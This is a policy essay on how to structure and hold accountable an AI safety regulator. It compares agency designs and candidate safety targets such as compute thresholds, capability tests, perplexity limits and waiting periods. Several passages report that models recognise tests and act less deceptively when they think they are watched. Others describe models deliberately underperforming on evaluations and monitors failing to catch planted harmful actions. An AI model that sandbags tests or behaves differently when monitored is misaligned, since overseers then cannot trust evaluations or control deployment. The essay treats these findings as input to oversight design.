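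The distortion is smaller when work on one task also helps with the other. A better test for dangerous abilities would let an AI regulator catch more dangerous models and approve safe ones faster, so pressure for quick approvals might encourage it to develop such tests. The distortion comes mainly from work that helps only one goal, such as a long search for dangers nobody has thought of yet.

### The argument for a focused mission

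The economists Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Jean Tirole, whose papers Biber cites, give another reason for focus. The officials they describe, like Tucker's, work hard to build a reputation for ability. But good results build a reputation only if outsiders know what the official was trying to achieve. If the head of an agency has four loosely stated missions, a poor result on one could mean poor work, or it could mean the head was concentrating on the other three. Officials then get less credit for effort and have less reason to work hard. The head of an agency with a single core mission can't explain a poor result by pointing to other missions.

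This argument is only partly useful for AI safety. Removing the promotional goal would stop launches from drawing effort away from safety, but outsiders still couldn't see the catastrophes avoided, so reputation would give officials little reason to work harder. Their motivation would have to come partly from elsewhere. Biber notes that a separate agency can build its identity around a goal that is hard to measure and recruit people who already care about it.

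### Biber's remedies for neglected goals

An agency could in principle solve the problem by inventing better measures of the goal it neglects. Biber thinks most won't, and uses the US Forest Service as his main example. Congress told the service to manage its forests for wildlife and recreation as well as timber. But its professional foresters had built their careers around timber and trained new staff to focus on it too, and for years they were slow to collect information on anything else. Congress was partly to blame, since it kept asking for more timber.

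Biber compares several ways in which a legislature could intervene:

| Remedy | American example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Take the decision back | Since 1964 only Congress can create or abolish wilderness areas | Legislators have little time |
| Split the agency | In 2002 Congress divided the immigration service into three | Somebody still has to coordinate connected decisions |
| Require the agency to study the neglected goal | Agencies must report on the environmental effects of major projects | It tends to change details, not plans |
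| Let another agency comment | Wildlife agencies advise on licences for hydroelectric dams | The licensing agency can ignore the advice |
| Let another agency enforce a minimum | The Fish and Wildlife Service checks whether federal projects would threaten a species' survival | Lawsuits and delay |

Advice from other agencies can change an agency's decisions. In 1986 Congress made the dam-licensing agency take the wildlife agencies' advice more seriously. A later study by J.R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman, which Biber describes, found that the agency then attached more environmental conditions to its licences. However, agencies often avoid criticising one another openly, and Biber suspects that advice has less influence when more is at stake. H.R. 9363 would give the federal AI testing center a similar advisory role, with the right to send its assessments to the National Security Council. If Biber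 is right, those assessments may have less influence when they warn about a leading developer's most valuable model.

An enforceable minimum is stronger, and it produces the same result as ranking the goals. A commerce department could keep promoting AI while a separate safety body had the power to block any model that fell short. But the legislature would have to define the minimum, and AI safety has no limit as obvious as the one in the rule on endangered species, which bars projects that threaten a species' existence.

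### The case for combining goals

The multitask argument also counts against an agency whose only goal is safety. If the agency delays a model that would have helped discover a medicine, the missing medicine won't be held against it, just as unbuilt nuclear plants weren't held against the nuclear regulator. An agency that answers only for disasters has good reason to be too slow, and it can impose large costs on other people without failing at its own job. OMB reviews whether the benefits of federal regulations exceed their costs, partly because the agencies that write them may overlook the costs.

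The law requires the Food and Drug Administration both to make sure that new drugs are safe and effective and to review them promptly. These goals conflict, but Congress couldn't sensibly give them to two agencies, because a single decision on each drug determines both how much danger patients face and how long they wait. Whether to release an AI model is a similar decision. If a safety agency opposed a release and a growth agency supported it, someone would still have to decide between them.

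Splitting an agency often just moves that choice elsewhere. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, Freeman and Rossi (2012) call coordination an "inevitable" challenge when Congress spreads powers over several agencies. A dispute between the agencies may go to the cabinet, which Tucker would consider an improvement because elected politicians would then make the trade-off. But they might make it in private, and a large economic department would usually have more influence than a small safety body. The dispute may instead end up in court, as happens with endangered species. If the law sets no acceptable level of risk, judges have no better basis for choosing than the agency had.

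An agency with several jobs can also share information between them more easily. In 2010, after the financial crisis, a House committee asked whether the Federal Reserve should keep supervising banks as well as setting interest rates. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, and Paul Volcker, a former chair, said it should. Supporters argued that close contact with banks gave the Fed useful data for setting interest rates and helped it decide when to lend in an emergency. Critics replied that the Fed might set interest rates to protect struggling banks and hide its own mistakes as a supervisor. Congress left supervision with the Fed, gave it a vice chair for that job, and moved consumer protection to a new bureau with its own director.

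The government had tried separation in offshore drilling too. Before 1982, one agency leased the seabed and another oversaw the companies that drilled there. According to Carrigan, the two agencies duplicated some work, overlooked other work and fought over jurisdiction, and the government failed to stop companies from taking oil without reporting it. The interior secretary created the Minerals Management Service largely to fix these problems. Breaking up that agency after the 2010 spill risked bringing some of them back, and the interior secretary at the time wrote in the break-up plan that the new bureaus would need to coordinate closely.

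This history suggests another reason mixed agencies scored low. An agency can limit the conflict between its goals by separating the staff who pursue them, but those staff then cooperate less. Carrigan thinks this is why mixed agencies did worse even when their staff understood the goals. In his formal model in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), coordination becomes more important just when confusion about priorities does the most damage. The 9-point gap therefore doesn't show that splitting the 38 mixed agencies would have raised their scores, because some of them may do connected work that two agencies would have done even worse.

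### When to separate and when to combine

Splitting two goals between agencies makes most sense when officials would otherwise have to help and restrain the same companies, when only one of the goals produces results that people can count, and when the two jobs compete for staff time but share little knowledge. A joint agency is better when both jobs depend on the same information, or when one decision settles both matters. A joint agency is also safer if outsiders can judge both results about equally well, since neither goal then has an unfair advantage.

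Promoting frontier AI and preventing catastrophes mostly meet the conditions for being assigned to separate agencies. Officials who attract investment or argue against foreign regulation learn little that would help them test whether a model can design a pathogen, and they can show results within months. By contrast, the people who test models, write safety standards and investigate incidents need to know about each other's findings. Giving all three jobs to one agency would add to its tasks without giving it more goals.

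It is harder to decide which agency should consider the harm from delay, because that harm can't be separated from the decision to release a model. A legislature could set deadlines and let an economic agency comment on the harm, much as wildlife agencies comment on dams. The safety body would have to answer in writing, but it would still make the decision and would not be judged by how many models it approved.

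## Candidates for a single measurable AI safety target

An AI safety agency with no duty to promote AI would have a single goal, but outsiders would still need a way to check its progress. In monetary policy, they can use the inflation rate. It directly measures the harm, which is fast-rising prices. A statistics office usually calculates it, and the central bank can't easily improve the figure without actually slowing price rises. Statisticians can also update the goods in the index as shopping habits change. The closest equivalent for AI would be a count of catastrophes, with a target of zero.

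### Why counting catastrophes fails

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is p every year, and each year is independent of the others. The chance of n years without one is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out a value of p "at 95% confidence" if it would make the quiet record less than 5% likely. The highest risk that a quiet record leaves open is therefore:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Years without a catastrophe | Highest annual risk still compatible with the record |
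|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A regulator who let the annual risk of catastrophe reach 40% would still have about one chance in 13 of finishing a five-year term without one. Confirming that the annual risk is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe. Counting model releases instead of years gives more data, but even 300 releases without a catastrophe rule out only risks above about 1% per release.

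The problem is worse than this because the risk varies from year to year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, years without a disaster while models are weak are little evidence about later years with stronger models.

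### Training compute

A legislature would therefore need a substitute that changes often enough to measure. The main candidates compare roughly as follows:

| Candidate | Link to catastrophe | Who measures it | How a company could game it | How fast it dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Weak, and getting weaker | The developer, with outside checks on chips | Train more efficiently | Within a few years |
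| Dangerous-capability tests | Fairly close for known dangers | Developers, government or outside testers | Train a model to do badly on them | Often within a year or two |
| Reported incidents | Unknown for the largest harms | Mostly the developer | Report less | Slowly |
| Expert probability estimates | Direct, if the experts are right | Whoever chooses the panel | Lobby over who sits on it | With each new model |
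| Audits of safety arguments | Direct, if the argument is sound | An auditor, using the developer's evidence | Leave out awkward evidence | With each new model |

Compute is the easiest of these to check. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why compute worked fairly well as a target for several years. Better models needed more chips and energy, which regulators could track, and researchers could roughly predict what a model could do from the resources that went into it.

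That link has since weakened. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he said a threshold at that level had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. The EU already uses that figure, but the FRONTIER Act would start at 10²⁶.

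backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the total includes the later stages of training, and worries that dangerous models will soon need too little computing power for a treaty to monitor. A commenter points out in reply that "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models having used more. The worry also seems premature, because at the rate Scher and colleagues calculate, someone training secretly on 16 H100 chips would need about two centuries to reach 10²⁶ operations.

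Compute is useful for deciding which companies to inspect. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and says policymakers should be able to replace the metric as well as the cutoff value. But using compute as the safety target would reward a company for finding a way to build an equally dangerous model with less of it.

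### Tests for dangerous capabilities

A test of whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen is much closer to the harm. But tests become less useful as models improve. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the results. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists 14 tests as "legacy", including Humanity's Last Exam.

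When a test finds every new model dangerous, it can no longer show whether the latest model is slightly or far more dangerous than the last. The regulator then needs a harder test, and if it writes that test itself, it also chooses how strictly the public will judge the regulator's own work.

Unlike prices, AI models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts from tests and real use and asked which were which. The best model did far better than chance, though not quite as well as people. Later that year, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models were less likely to act deceptively when their written reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that it had become more common for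 models to distinguish tests from real use.

If a model produces a working attack on a computer system, the test has shown that it has that capability, even if the model recognized that it was being tested. Good behavior, or failure at a dangerous task, is much weaker evidence of safety because the model might act differently outside the test. Capability tests are therefore better at proving danger than at proving safety, and a safety target needs proof of safety.

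### Incidents, forecasts and safety cases

Smaller incidents are more common than catastrophes, so their number can change visibly within a few years. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a reporting system partly for this reason. But a regulator with a target of fewer reports could meet it most easily by discouraging reporting.

Outsiders could partly correct for this. Suppose developers report 30 incidents in a year, and journalists and security researchers independently find 10, of which developers had reported six. If those 10 are typical, developers report about 60% of incidents, and the true total is about 50. A regulator could set a target for raising that share, which would reward openness. But the incidents outsiders can find are probably not typical, because most escapes from a laboratory leave no public trace. Nobody knows how many small escapes occur for each catastrophe, either.

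Experts can estimate the risk directly, but they disagree too much for their estimates to serve as a target. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on ordinary questions, gave 0.38%. A government could therefore cut its official risk estimate to about an eighth by replacing the specialists on its panel with superforecasters.

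Track records haven't settled the dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, checked the short-term predictions in 2025. Both groups had badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, and participants' short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to how worried they were about the long term. Scoring verifiers on forecasts of frequent events would still expose the careless verifiers, but it may not show whose estimate of the probability of catastrophe to believe.

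A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Unlike any single number, it can cover safeguards, security and staff as well as the model. In 2025 Anthropic published a report arguing that the risk of its models sabotaging people's work was very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion but not all of the reasoning. Such a review is valuable, but it produces a judgement, and a second auditor might reach a different one.

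A safety case can also fail badly when everyone expects it to conclude that the system is safe. A British Nimrod aircraft exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, after its safety case had missed the fire hazard. The official inquiry found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In late 2026 the leading developers began to argue publicly over a different measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that companies compare models by perplexity and agree on common limits based on it and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached "a certain concrete milestone".

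Suppose a test sentence continues with four words, and a model had given those words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4:

1. Multiply the probabilities, which gives 1/256.
2. Take the fourth root, because there are four words. This gives 1/4, a kind of average.
3. Turn it upside down. The perplexity is 4.

On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model might give the same words probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, for a perplexity of about 2.8. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 1.04 for the second. Real models predict fragments of words, but the calculation is the same.

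Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed perplexity as a measure for a broader plan. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would evolve, and companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grew. In a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses this as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That goes too far, since a limit that moves only after a demonstration could be strict, but it would depend on who judged the demonstration, and Pachocki didn't name anyone.

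Perplexity has advantages over the other candidates. It is a single number, and it has kept improving while ordinary tests became obsolete, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. It also reflects better training methods, which a compute threshold does not capture. Using OpenAI's figures for 13 models, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. OpenAI measured the loss on a small set of its own unpublished code, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the acceleration is partly an artefact of the measurement.

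However, perplexity is an odd measure for setting limits "relative to people". Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next word than even a small version of GPT-3. By that measure, AI overtook humans years ago, when it could do little harm. Also, no one knows which dangerous ability will appear at which level of loss.

### Kaplan's figures

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

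The main one is that it covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for doing tasks well. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) gives Kaplan's comparison:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
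| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Suppose companies had agreed never to build a model with a loss below 0.89. They could have built o3 but not GPT-4.5, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. A safety limit has to cap the most a model can do, but Kaplan concludes that loss usually indicates the least it can do, not the most.

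The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the method puts many tests and models on one scale, so analysts can score a model using only some of the tests. They can also add harder tests as old ones become too easy, much as statisticians update a price index. Anthropic calculated the scores for its competitor's models itself, but few people would dispute that o3 was much more capable than GPT-4o.

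The two measures even show progress speeding up at different times. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason step by step. The loss curve didn't bend until almost two years later. A regulator watching only perplexity would have reported slow progress during one of the fastest periods so far.

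Kaplan's second objection is that developers can change a model's perplexity by changing how they train it or format the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so the product in the calculation would be zero and the perplexity infinite. An auditor would notice that trick, but might miss a subtler one or be unable to tell whether an unusual training method was a trick.

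Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies, because each measures it with its own data and units. This seems to be the easiest problem to fix. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for all of them.

The third objection is that companies could respond to a limit by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers potentially less safe. They could also keep discovering better pretraining methods and save them for later, so that progress would jump when the limit rose or somebody broke it. Larsen and colleagues take this second problem seriously and want to limit research on pretraining methods too. They still support a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would gain some time and companies could improve the standard later. I find this a persuasive argument for adopting the limit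 as one rule among several, but it doesn't make perplexity a measure of safety.

Kaplan would track three things instead: the capability of finished models, their ability to evade the systems that monitor them, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors working within the companies would verify the figures. Lorica likewise thinks AI's share of the research and people's ability to monitor AI deserve at least as much attention as model performance. These measures probably describe the danger better, but they don't produce a single number. If capability rises while monitoring improves, somebody has to decide whether the combination is acceptable.

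### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's November essay proposes rules for companies instead of a numerical target for the whole industry. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles for legislation, which cover risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies with employee-like access, a speed limit on AI self-improvement, and pacing the frontier more generally.

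The speed limit is the most concrete candidate. After training a model that advances the frontier, a company would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

Suppose AI could design and train its own successor in 30 days, and each model had to finish before the next could start:

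| Waiting period | Generations of models per year |
|---|---|
| None | about 12 |
| 14 days | about 8 |
| 60 days | about 4 |
| 90 days | about 3 |

An evaluator with access to a company's records could check the dates, and no company could shorten the 60-day wait by formatting a test differently. The wait would also cover gains from reinforcement learning, which a perplexity limit leaves out. The gap between 14 and 60 days is some evidence that companies will restrain themselves less on their own than under a common rule.

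But a waiting period is an instrument in Tucker's sense, like a fixed interest rate. It allows time for tests without specifying what the tests must show. Unless the regulator could extend it, the period would end on schedule even if testers had found something alarming. The law would also have to define which models advance the frontier, which would require a measure of capability. Otherwise, a company could release ten small improvements and argue that none of them counted.

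### Why a capability target isn't a safety target

Perplexity, compute and index scores all measure how powerful a model is. Safety also depends on who can use the model, how well its safeguards work and how it tends to behave when unmonitored. Suppose a strong model would help 100 criminals a year carry out serious attacks if it had no safeguards, but its safeguards stop 99% of them. A weaker model would help only 10 without safeguards, but its safeguards stop half. The strong model then leads to one attack a year and the weak one to five, yet a capability target would favour the weak one. Theft also makes a model more dangerous without changing its perplexity.

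A limit on capability is also a limit on risk only when capability is low. A model that can't help anyone make a weapon is safe in that respect even if thieves publish it, but a limit that strict would also rule out everything useful that a stronger model could do. Above that level, a regulator needs evidence about safeguards. OpenAI's plan requires a demonstration before each step, but nobody has defined what it must show. The milestone for monitoring AI has no unit, unlike a model's loss, which Pachocki can report to three decimal places.

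### What the regulator could answer for

If a regulator can observe capability but not safety, legislators can reasonably hold it responsible for measuring capability correctly and in time, but not for the level of risk. Timing matters because the strongest models are often unreleased. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) notes that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, the latest of which scored well above anything Anthropic had released. A regulator that tested only released products would have missed this model.

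Outsiders could check a regulator's accuracy by giving it models with a known hidden ability and counting how many it caught. Britain's AI Security Institute tried something like this in 2025. One team trained some models to do badly on tests on purpose, and another team couldn't reliably pick them out. A little extra training on the task restored those models' full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too. Tests like these could supply enough cases for a reliable estimate, which a count of catastrophes can't. In a year, a regulator could test 300 hidden abilities, and catching all of them would show that it misses fewer than about 1% of abilities like these.

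The regulator could also be held accountable for applying a limit set by legislators. Whether a company exceeded the limit without the required safeguards is a yes-or-no question. If a model correctly judged to be below the limit caused a catastrophe, the fault would lie mainly with the legislators who set the limit, unless the regulator had evidence that it was too high and kept quiet. A central bank, by contrast, controls the interest rate and is accountable for an outcome, inflation.

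Some measurements track safety more closely. A regulator could pay outside experts to break a model's safeguards, then publish how many hours they needed. It could also plant harmful actions among an AI agent's work and publish how many the developer's monitors caught. If monitors caught 95% of planted actions last year and 80% this year, control has probably weakened, even if nothing has gone wrong. But these figures cover only dangers that somebody thought to test for, so the multitask argument implies that legislators shouldn't judge the regulator by them alone.
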